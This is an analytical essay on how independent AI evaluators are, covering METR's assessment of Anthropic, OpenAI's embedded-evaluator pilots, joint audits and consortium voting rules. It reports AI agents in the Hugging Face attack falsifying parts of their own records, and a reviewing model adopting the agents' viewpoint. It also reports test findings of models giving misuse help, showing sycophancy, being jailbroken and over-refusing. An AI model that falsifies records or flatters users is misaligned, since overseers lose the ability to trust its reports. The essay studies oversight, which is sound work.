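Transluce's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is still a serious restriction. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how much such results can add. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone could support the view that Anthropic's progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The data from internal models contradict that view, and METR could not have published them under Transluce's terms.

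Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a safeguard because the Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors and can put pressure on its executives. But the Foundation and OpenAI belong to the same corporate group, so the committee can't replace an outside reader.

Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessment. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well be useful, perhaps more useful than another report. But until Goodfire publishes findings over which it has editorial control, a checker should treat it as a technical adviser to OpenAI, even leaving aside the conflicts its investors create.

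### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November is the best available test of whether an evaluator can contradict a company that controls its evidence. Over 11 weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Bot Mutiny also reports that the team member who had been in job talks with Anthropic had declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

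Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

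Anthropic's public sentence was literally consistent with its estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Someone who read only the public report could not have discovered this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

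METR could state these conclusions freely, but it reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative for them. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress (improvements in how efficiently Anthropic trains its models) and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

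The remaining public evidence supports a wide range of estimates. METR's main analysis of test scores put the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. A reader with only these figures could believe that Anthropic had barely accelerated or that its pace had nearly tripled. METR's confidence in "about twice" therefore rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot check. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

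McCandlish admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. This is a plausible reason for hiding the methods behind the speed-up. It is less convincing for summary measures, unless they would also reveal the methods, which an outsider can't judge. One solution would be to let a government institute read the full version and say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

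The assessment is good evidence that Anthropic didn't dictate METR's conclusions. METR criticised Anthropic when the company was about to sell shares to the public, and it described Anthropic's redactions. METR's staff also seem to have been free to go further than the official text. Ajeya Cotra of METR said in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

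The case for METR's independence would be stronger if its main finding had been less welcome to Anthropic. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Anthropic's chief executive was already arguing that AI development was going too fast. The check that Anthropic dropped might have been more awkward for the company, because a finding that very little computing power went to safety would have undermined its reputation for caution. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for dropping the check, and METR might have found nothing embarrassing. But an evaluator's critical finding on one subject doesn't show what it would have reported on another that the company closed to it.

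Readers also cannot tell from the assessment whether METR toned anything down before publication. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. A lesser-known evaluator would have more to fear, because a company could drop it without attracting much attention.

### The promise of "employee-like access"

In September, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Two months later, Transluce said its access was not comparable.

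Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the four assessors had very narrow access and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews help evaluators find their blind spots. Slack messages would also be useful because most people wrote them without an evaluator in mind.

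Lama Ahmad, OpenAI's frontier assurances lead, replied that the company was giving assessors "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models" its researchers use. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, pointed to the lack of standards for embedded evaluation and said that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

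OpenAI is right that there is no agreed standard, and it makes sense to start a new programme with limited pilots. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why the pilots fall short of Altman's promise. The Forum had published minimum conditions for embedded evaluators in September, and Anthropic had given METR's team broader access in October. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as part of its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. The fuller assessment planned with Transluce will be a fair test of whether OpenAI still intends to keep that promise.

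Narrow access doesn't by itself make an evaluator less independent. Transluce could reach an independent conclusion about the few models it can access, but readers might mistake it for a conclusion about OpenAI as a whole. An evaluator should therefore state the scope of its evaluation in the first paragraph of its report, and journalists should repeat that scope.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Boise State Public Radio, all three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. Korbak called Altman's statement "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

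The broadcaster's report gives no reason for the dismissals, either from OpenAI or from the three employees, so it doesn't establish that anyone was dismissed for contact with evaluators. Having worked with an evaluator can't protect someone from being dismissed for other reasons.

A contract that protects an evaluator from retaliation doesn't protect the evaluator's sources inside the company, so employees may become more careful about what they tell evaluators. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators. A contract can fill this gap by letting any employee speak to the evaluator in private and forbidding the company to ask who did. If the company dismisses one of the evaluator's main contacts during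 an assessment or within a year of it, a board committee should review the reasons.

### Terms for a new contract

Suppose Larkspur wants Brackwater, the second testing firm from the earlier example, to work inside its offices. Their contract could include these terms:

- If Larkspur withdraws a topic after the work starts, Brackwater may say so and publish what it has found.
- Larkspur may reject a team member only because of security, confidentiality or a conflict of interest, and must give the reason in writing.
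- Brackwater publishes a list of its requests for access and Larkspur's answers, without revealing secrets.
- Any employee may speak to Brackwater in private.
- Larkspur has 30 days to request redactions, on grounds listed in the contract. Brackwater marks each redaction and states whether it affects a conclusion.
- If they disagree about a passage, Brackwater removes it, publishes the rest on time and says that it objects. An arbitrator whom neither side employs then decides whether to restore the passage.
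- Larkspur may end the engagement early only for a serious breach, and Brackwater may publish its findings up to that point.

The evaluator must be able to publish its conclusions without the company's approval and tell readers about any restriction that affected those conclusions. If either protection is missing, nobody should call the report independent, however honest its writers are. The other terms affect how much weight the report deserves.

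By this standard, Anthropic's first-tier reviews aren't independent, and neither is the October review that Anthropic could have vetoed. The pilot by METR and Redwood also fails, because they couldn't disclose redactions. METR's assessment of 5 November passes, despite the missing evidence. Transluce's pilot passes for OpenAI's released models but not for its internal ones.

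## Joint audits and companies that test each other

Good contract terms protect each evaluator separately. If Larkspur hires both Fenwick and Brackwater, a checker also has to find out how the two firms shared the work. A report with both names on it may contain two complete assessments, one assessment split between the firms, or one firm's assessment that the other only read.

### Four ways to share an assessment

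When each evaluator does the whole evaluation, a company has to mislead or pressure both of them to hide a flaw. This is the most expensive arrangement, and it gives each evaluator a reason to leave the hard parts to the other, which economists call free riding. Suppose an extra week of tests costs $10,000 and cuts the chance of missing a serious flaw by 15 percentage points, and missing the flaw would cost $100,000 in lost reputation. An evaluator working alone would run the tests, because they save it $15,000 on average. If two evaluators, Fenwick and Brackwater, would split the blame equally, the tests save each of them only $7,500, which is less than the tests cost, so neither has a financial reason to run them.

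Dividing the work is cheaper and lets specialists do what they are good at. But each part then has only one evaluator, so nobody confirms anybody else's findings. The evaluators can also miss problems that no part covers. For example, Fenwick might test whether Larkspur's model can write malicious software, and Brackwater might test whether a filter blocks it, while neither tries asking for the software in ten harmless-looking pieces.

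At the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, no auditor saw the whole bank until 1987, because Ernst & Whinney audited its Luxembourg business and Price Waterhouse audited its business in the Cayman Islands. Moving to a single auditor did not solve the problem. Price Waterhouse then took over the entire audit, but regulators did not close the bank for fraud until 1991.

One evaluator can instead review the other's work. That catches mistakes at modest cost, but a reviewer who reads only the finished report can't see what the first evaluator left out. The colleges in the Gujarat experiment avoided this problem by remeasuring the pollution themselves. A reviewer may also be lenient with a firm that will review the reviewer's own work next year.

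When developers test each other, each gets tests designed by people at a rival company who know the technology well. The danger is that the companies will go easy on each other, since each can answer a harsh report with one of its own.

### France's two auditors

Joint audits have been used longest for company accounts. France has required listed companies to appoint two auditors since 1966, and later extended the rule to other companies that publish consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company's figures with those of its subsidiaries. The auditors must come from separate firms. They divide the work in a balanced way, change the division from time to time, review each other's part and sign one report. Each is responsible for the opinion on the entire accounts, and if they disagree, they must state both views.

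Researchers have had trouble showing that joint audits improve audit quality, which they mostly measure by "abnormal accruals", the part of a company's profit that neither its cash flow nor its ordinary business explains. These can be a sign of manipulation. *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement* (Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen, 2009) found fewer signs of inflated profits at French companies where one of the two auditors was a Big Four accounting firm, and fewer still where both were. Because all the companies it compared had two auditors, the study can help a company choose a pair but doesn't show whether two auditors are better than one.

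Comparisons with single audits are less encouraging. André and colleagues (2016), in *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?*, found that French companies paid more for audits than similar British and Italian ones, without any measurable gain in quality. Lesage, Ratzinger-Sakel and Kettunen (2017) found that joint audits in Denmark, which dropped its two-auditor rule in 2005, had also cost more than single audits, with no difference in quality. Zerni and colleagues (2012) found better accounts at Swedish companies with two auditors, but those companies had chosen to have two, and careful companies may be more likely to do that.

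Abnormal accruals are a crude measure, so joint audits may have benefits that these studies missed. For example, the second auditor in France is often a mid-sized firm, which gains experience with large clients that it would not get otherwise. This could matter more in AI evaluation than in accounting, because AI evaluation is short of qualified firms. But Deng and colleagues (2014) showed in a theoretical model that pairing a large firm with a small one can make an audit worse, because one firm free rides on the other and the company can play them off against each other.

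For AI, the lesson I would draw from France is about the rules more than the number of auditors.

Each evaluator should be responsible for the whole conclusion, read the other's raw evidence, and be free to publish a disagreement. If they also swap parts of the evaluation each year, one may notice gaps the other left the year before.

### When two firms count as one

Two firms can have different owners and still not be separate. KPMG's French and German firms, for example, are separate companies that share a name and methods. The EU's Audit Directive deals with this through its definition of a "network", a larger structure that aims at cooperation and also has at least one of these features:

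- profit-sharing or cost-sharing
- common ownership, control or management
- common quality-control policies and procedures
- a common business strategy
- a common brand name
- a significant part of their professional resources in common

The definition is broader than that of a corporate group because it covers firms that no single owner controls. A consortium could use it to decide whether two evaluators may share a joint audit, though this would still take some judgement. For example, members of the AI Evaluator Forum cooperate, and several follow AEF-1. Following AEF-1 shouldn't make two evaluators a network, even if someone could call it a common quality-control policy, because it is a public standard that any evaluator can adopt, much as rival accountants follow the same auditing standards. Shared staff and budgets are better evidence that two evaluators belong to a network.

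### The Hugging Face investigation

Three people carried out the outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names them as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, a Redwood Research employee "contracting with METR". Redwood Research published the same report on its own site, where the opening gives Greenblatt's title, Chief Scientist, but does not mention his contract with METR.

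Press accounts of the same work counted the participants differently. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) described one "outside team" from METR and Redwood. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) described "two independent research firms". Mother Jones counted three people. All three descriptions are defensible, but depending on the account, a reader could believe that one, two or three parties had confirmed the findings.

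It was a single investigation with one set of data and one report. A checker should ask who paid Greenblatt and who directed his work. If METR did both, Redwood supplied an expert but not a second organisation's judgement. One contract hardly makes METR and Redwood a network, but at the time they were also working together on the pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had already proposed for such incidents. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The question was reasonable, since some of the agents' tasks were impossible, but it also drew attention to a cause outside the company. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its planned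 remedies.

The investigators took no payment. They could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had contained more than 100. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They stated at the top of the public report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

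The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems, so they depended on the data it gave them. They began with about 80 transcripts of agents' work and soon had about 285. To see how much was missing, they took a random sample of messages the agents had sent and tried to identify which agent wrote each one. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied roughly 1,000 more transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced them.

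This check is worth copying in any joint audit, because a second evaluator adds little if both work from the same incomplete data. The extra transcripts also changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records.

Adding more organisations would not have fixed another weakness. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They acknowledged that the model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it reviewed, and that it might have misled them without their noticing. A second team could have reduced this risk by using another developer's model.

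OpenAI published its own report on the same day. The two investigations weren't independent, although Axios called them parallel, because OpenAI drew partly on the outside team's work and saw the team's drafts. The outside team didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weak confirmation of their findings.

METR wrote with unusual frankness that it depends on good relationships with companies, and that worry about discouraging future investigations had influenced its judgement calls on drafting and redactions. It stood by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air crashes. The NTSB lets airlines and manufacturers help gather facts but keeps them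 out of its analysis. That division would suit AI incidents well. OpenAI's engineers could explain the data without commenting on the tone of the conclusions.

### Joint tests by government institutes

The government institutes in the International Network have tested models together since 2024. Unlike METR and Redwood, they could start with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so they didn't need a developer's permission.

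In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The test covered academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when answering from a given text. The institutes found that small differences in how someone runs a test can change the result. Two institutes that agree about the model may therefore report different scores only because they used different settings.

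The next exercise, in early 2025, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Speakers of each language checked an AI model's grades. Safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English. The institutes used a common method but divided the languages among themselves, so one institute's results in Korean don't confirm another's in French. A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on cybersecurity.

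All three exercises were mainly meant to improve testing methods, and nobody should cite them as ten governments' approval of a model. The network has since put more effort into common guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members agreed evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat them, but disagreed on how flexible report templates should be. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), members met industry leaders and civil society groups in Seoul in July 2026, and individual institutes wrote papers on separate questions.

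The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends in its guide that evaluators use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. This makes it easier to explain why two institutes disagree, but a fault in the grader will affect both. The Network also recognises a related risk, that automated grading steers evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. In a joint test, the institutes could run one common set of tests to check that their results match, and each could add tests of its own design.

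### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) reports its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

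Anthropic mainly tested how models behave in difficult simulated situations. It found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with misuse, including requests for bomb recipes and advice on planning terrorist attacks. Often a simple direct request was enough. It judged o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

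OpenAI found that the Claude models were slightly better than o3 at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safety training) than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of whether models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, which avoided many errors but made them less useful.

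Both companies disclosed their terms of access. They used the same interfaces as ordinary software developers, and each relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. They exchanged results before publication, which Bowman and colleagues said was to avoid major misunderstandings. Neither company mentions a right to veto or redact the other's report. Bowman and colleagues also thanked an outsider, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, for helping to arrange the exercise.

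Each company's tests suited some models better than others. Anthropic used a text-based set-up built for Claude, which almost certainly caused GPT-4o and o3 to make clear errors with their tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also used Claude to conduct and score the conversations, although the scorer usually couldn't see which model it was judging. One of OpenAI's tests replayed conversations that people had devised to defeat OpenAI's own models, which probably helped Claude. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

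The exercise gave each company an outsider's findings about its models, and some of Anthropic's tests covered behaviour that OpenAI hadn't made a priority, such as whistleblowing. But the stakes were low because the models were already on sale, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 before the results came out, so it could answer criticism by pointing to improvements. Testing unreleased models would be more useful but much harder to agree on, because each company would be showing its rival a future product. Bowman and colleagues expected coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's work, and thought that publishing test materials might be easier to expand.

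### Whether competitors are independent of each other

Anthropic and OpenAI each gain when the other's model looks unsafe, but they also share interests. Both could lose customers and face stricter rules if a finding alarms the public about AI in general.

Those shared interests don't always favour light regulation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models could benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight ones. Critics such as David Sacks call this regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition. A month later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that all the frontier companies had settled on the word "pacing" and signed a joint letter about it. None of this shows that the companies soften their tests of each other, but they can evidently agree on a public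 position when it serves their interests.

Whether a competitor is independent therefore depends on what it finds.

| What the tester reports | Who gains | Weight to give it |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's model is less safe than its own | The tester | Less, unless others can repeat the test |
| The rival's model is safer than its own | The rival | More |
| Both companies' models have a serious problem | Neither | More |
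| Both companies' models are safe enough | Both | Least, until an outsider confirms it |

By this reasoning, Anthropic's praise for o3 is fairly strong evidence, though companies testing each other may also exchange compliments. Anthropic's criticism of GPT-4.1 deserves more caution, but it published examples that others could try. The finding that no model from either developer was "egregiously misaligned" may well have been correct, but it most needed outside confirmation because neither company had a commercial reason to dispute it.

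Large American accounting firms began reviewing each other's audit quality in the late 1970s, long before AI companies tested each other's models. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed a review by Deloitte, one of its main competitors. One clean review doesn't prove that the reviewers were lenient, but Congress lost confidence in the system and that year created a public body to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

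AI developers could make mutual testing more credible without waiting for such a body. When two companies test each other, each could submit its findings to a government institute before seeing the other's, so that neither could bargain over what to leave out. Three companies could also test in a circle, with Anthropic testing OpenAI, OpenAI testing Google, and Google testing Anthropic, so that no company tests the one that tests it. All three would still share an interest in reassuring the public.

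## Writing membership and voting rules for a consortium

Three companies can agree by letter to test one another, but a larger group that works together for years usually forms a consortium with members, votes and a board. The consortium's rules affect how much a checker can conclude from its statements. If one corporate group can join as five members under different names, a vote of the members may reflect little more than that group's opinion.

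A consortium needs stricter membership and voting rules if it chooses evaluators, pays them or approves their reports, because its voting members then have power over the evaluators' independence. A consortium that only drafts guidance can admit almost anyone, since readers can judge the guidance for themselves. Founders should settle these rules before the first members join, because changing them later will usually require the consent of members who would lose votes.

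### Who may join

AI bodies have chosen very different membership rules. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires a firm to be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. An evaluator with no models of its own can't meet the first requirement. The restriction at least makes clear that the Forum's reports give the industry's view.

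Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. That is normal for a young association, but Transluce may compete with other evaluators for assessments, so its staff shouldn't rule on a rival's application. The conditions in the Forum's September letter apply to evaluators that work inside AI companies. They aren't conditions for joining, so a checker can't assume that every member meets them. The Forum could change that by asking each applicant to agree to them.

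Developers and evaluators both belong to the AI Consortium (called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026), which is run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It is open to any organisation that can contribute expertise, products, data or models, and more than 280 have joined. According to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026), NIST selects participants from complete applications, first come, first served. That is fair for a research project, but if the consortium voted, a developer could gain votes by encouraging a dozen friendly organisations to apply early.

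MLCommons, which builds benchmarks for comparing AI systems, welcomes companies, academics, nonprofits, governments and individuals, according to its *Our Members* page. Individual membership helps independent researchers, but it also lets a company's employees join separately. NIST avoids this by admitting only organisations. A consortium that wants individual members can instead count each of them as part of their employer's group.

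Trade associations raise a similar problem, because a company could take part once under its own name and again through its association. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has rules for this. W3C (2018) defines a "Member Consortium" as an association that pools resources for some purpose other than taking part in W3C. W3C (2017) gives membership rights to the association's paid staff, its official representative and up to four other people, or more if W3C's staff agree. If the association's members are individuals, they must disclose their employers and represent the association's broad interests. A secretariat can check the disclosures but would find it hard to tell whose interests someone is representing.

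### Developers and evaluators in one body

Whoever writes the rules has to decide whether evaluated companies may be members alongside the organisations that evaluate them. Developers know how their systems work, and they are more likely to cooperate with rules they helped to write. But an evaluator that hopes to work at Larkspur next year will find it awkward to vote against the company, especially by a show of hands.

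Membership classes can keep most of the benefit of including developers while limiting their control. Developers could vote on technical guidance and the budget but not on who evaluates whom, what evaluators earn, how the consortium disciplines them or what their reports conclude. Secret ballots would help with the remaining votes. Other people can contribute without a vote. In draft rules for its Open Projects, the nonprofit standards organisation OASIS (2022) lets anyone submit comments and bug reports, and gives a separate governing board its own defined role.

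A consortium that has a rule on affiliated companies should avoid using "affiliate" as the name of a membership class. MLCommons' *Get Involved* page, for example, offers "Member or Affiliate status", where an affiliate is somebody who joins in a particular class, not a company under common control.

### One group, one vote

A consortium can start from W3C's rule on related members. W3C (2014) treats two members as related if one is a subsidiary of the other or if "Both Members are subsidiaries of a common entity". A subsidiary is an organisation over which another has "effective control and/or majority ownership". Related members must disclose the relationship, and they share one vote when the membership votes.

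The words "effective control" matter in AI because a test based only on majority ownership could treat the OpenAI Foundation as separate from OpenAI, which it controls with a minority stake.

W3C also treats members as related if they have an employment or consulting contract that affects their participation. This clause would work less well for AI consortia. Suppose Brackwater evaluates three developers under contract, and all four belong to the same consortium. Brackwater might count as related to each developer, and a literal reader could conclude that all four share one vote, even though the developers compete. It is better to combine votes only where there is control, and to require evaluators like Brackwater to withdraw from decisions about their clients.

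Under later W3C rules, members who lose good standing can't vote in ballots. PPC Land's *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates* explains that a group of related members keeps its good standing as long as one of them does. This follows from treating the group as one voter.

The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source software projects, applies the idea to board seats. One of its projects, the eBPF Foundation, supports a technology for running programs inside the core of an operating system. Under its charter, "Only one Member that is part of a group of Related Companies" may appoint a board representative or nominate one for election by a class of members. The group may have no more than two representatives on the board, however they are chosen. The second seat allows for someone who joins the board another way, for example by chairing a technical committee.

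The OpenInfra Foundation has a very similar clause but lets its board approve exceptions to the limits on representatives. An exception can be useful when a group employs two people with rare skills, but the group should not vote on its own exception, since it already has a seat on the board.

Linux Foundation charters generally define related companies by ownership of more than half the votes. This is easier to check than effective control, but it misses organizations that control a company without holding most of its votes, such as the OpenAI Foundation. An AI consortium would do well to combine W3C's definition of related companies with the Linux Foundation's limit on seats.

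The membership agreement of OASIS gives each organisation "a maximum of one vote in all consortium-wide and governance ballots", however many projects it joins. This wording doesn't settle whether two subsidiaries count as one organisation or two, so a drafter who borrows it should add a definition. The agreement also doesn't limit how many representatives an organisation may send to technical committees, where OASIS has traditionally let individuals vote. A company that sent five people could therefore have five votes on a draft but only one in the final ballot. Because much of a standard is developed in committee, a group limit should apply there too.

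### Affiliates in the AI consortia

The consortium's first member list (NIST, 2024) contains the clearest case of affiliates with separate memberships. It includes Microsoft and GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018. It also includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as the Frontier Model Forum, which those four companies founded. Microsoft was therefore present under its own name, through a subsidiary and through an association.

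An extra membership did little harm if the consortium didn't vote. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* describe task groups and research agreements but don't mention votes, board seats or a rule on affiliates. One group prepares first drafts of standards, which then go to private standards bodies with their own voting rules. An extra membership may still give a company more influence over those drafts, and the first version of a text often shapes the later debate.

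Two of NIST's practices are worth copying. Each member must name everyone who works on the project, even informally, so a register of affiliations could cover them all. When members describe their participation, they must use a fixed statement that includes the words "NIST does not evaluate commercial products under this Consortium", so a developer can't advertise its membership as proof that its models are safe.

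The Coalition for Secure AI is an example of how quickly a list can go out of date. It began in July 2024 as an OASIS Open Project, and its founding sponsors included Google and the cloud security company Wiz. Eight months later, Google agreed to buy Wiz. The Frontier Model Forum's four founders would all keep their votes under a rule based on control, because none of them controls another.

The table compares the five bodies. "Check" marks a point to look up in the charter, bylaws or membership agreement, where consortia usually put such rules.

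| Body | Who may join | Rule on affiliates | Affiliates with separate memberships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Firms that develop or deploy frontier models | Not among its three criteria; check | None among the founders |
| NIST AI Consortium | Any organisation that can contribute | Not in its FAQs; check | Microsoft and GitHub in 2024 |
| MLCommons | Organisations and individuals | Check | Check |
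| Coalition for Secure AI | Check | Check | Google and Wiz both joined before their deal |
| AI Evaluator Forum | Check | Check | Check; some members share directors or funders |

### Balance between interests

A consortium also needs a rule on the balance of interests, because a limit on corporate groups doesn't stop six unrelated developers from outvoting three evaluators. The best-known rule is from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits organisations that write American standards. Under its historical criteria, given in ANSI (2025), no single interest category should make up more than one-third of a body that votes on safety-related standards, or a majority of a body that votes on other standards.

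These fractions are flexible. A body that doesn't meet them has to look for more participants from other categories, and ANSI can approve a different formula. A consortium that wants a firm limit has to write it into its own rules.

The standards body must consider at least three interest categories: producers, users and general interest. It may add others, such as insurers, regulators and testing laboratories. In AI, evaluators should have their own category, because their interests differ from those of developers and the public. ANSI also says that "interest categories shall not be created for the purpose of avoiding balance requirements". Without that rule, AI companies could split themselves into model developers and cloud providers and take two-thirds of the seats.

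With only three categories, limiting each to one-third of the seats forces an equal split. A board of ten can't comply, because three seats per category fill only nine. A fourth category would allow a split such as 3, 3, 2 and 2.

Two categories of members can still join to outvote the rest. ANSI gives an example of consensus in which most members vote and at least two-thirds of the voters approve. If everyone votes on a board of three developers, three evaluators and three others, the developers and evaluators have the six votes they need. If the evaluators depend on the developers for access, the other three members may not be able to protect the public's interest. The consortium could require at least one vote in favor from each category before it weakens a rule on independence.

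ANSI typically classifies members by the business or other interests of their employer or sponsor, and it requires them to disclose funding that might change the classification. A charity that calls itself a public-interest group but gets nearly all its money from Larkspur should be classified with the developers.

*The Advisory Forum*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the forum advising on the European Union's AI Act must balance commercial and non-commercial interests and, within the commercial half, small and large businesses. The second requirement stops the largest companies from taking all the commercial seats. The European Commission appoints the members, so it can correct an imbalance. A consortium with first-come admission will be balanced only if the right organisations apply.

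NIST has a stricter procedure for writing American standards than for admitting members to its AI Consortium. Under NIST (2025), the announcement of a new standard must name the interest categories that NIST expects to be represented on the voting body. An AI consortium could also name its expected categories before it opens applications, and reserve some seats for each.

### Funders' rights and withdrawal from decisions

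Many consortia in effect sell board seats. At the eBPF Foundation, every Platinum Member appoints a board representative, while Silver Members elect theirs. This is reasonable for shared software, since the companies that pay for it generally want it to work, but much less reasonable when the consortium oversees evaluations of the companies that fund it.

Funders can reasonably expect to see the budget and audited accounts, and to leave when their commitment ends. They should not get a seat in return for a payment, see findings early, or take money back after a bad report. The same limits would suit the pooled fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose. Fees can keep out useful members, which is why MLCommons doesn't charge academics, individuals and small start-ups. The rules should state whether members who pay nothing can vote, and in a safety consortium those members should have a vote.

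Withdrawal rules cover ties that fall short of control. Directors should leave the room, not just abstain, when a decision affects their own group, a company that owns shares in their organisation or a client that provides a large part of their organisation's income. The accountants' 15% limit would work as the income threshold. A competitor's representative can explain the technical facts of a case before leaving but shouldn't vote on a rival's penalty.

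If too many directors withdraw, two or three people may decide for everyone. The rules should set a minimum number of directors and name an outside panel to take over when the board falls below it.

### When one member buys another

NIST lists Nvidia and Hugging Face as separate members, which they were in 2024. If a consortium combined members' votes only when control changed hands, the two would keep separate votes until Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face closed, even though Hugging Face's shareholders are already waiting for Nvidia to pay them.

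When one member agrees to buy another, the consortium's rules should suspend the vote of the company being bought from the day the two companies sign the deal, and restore it if the deal fails. This is better than telling them to agree on a joint vote, because competition law generally expects merging companies to act separately until the deal closes.

If one member buys another, the combined group should give up the extra seat when the deal closes, and the consortium should fill it from the same interest category. Otherwise, a developer could reduce the number of evaluators on the board by buying one. If a group sells a division or turns it into a separate company, the rules should also require the new company to apply for membership like anyone else and show that its former owner no longer controls it.

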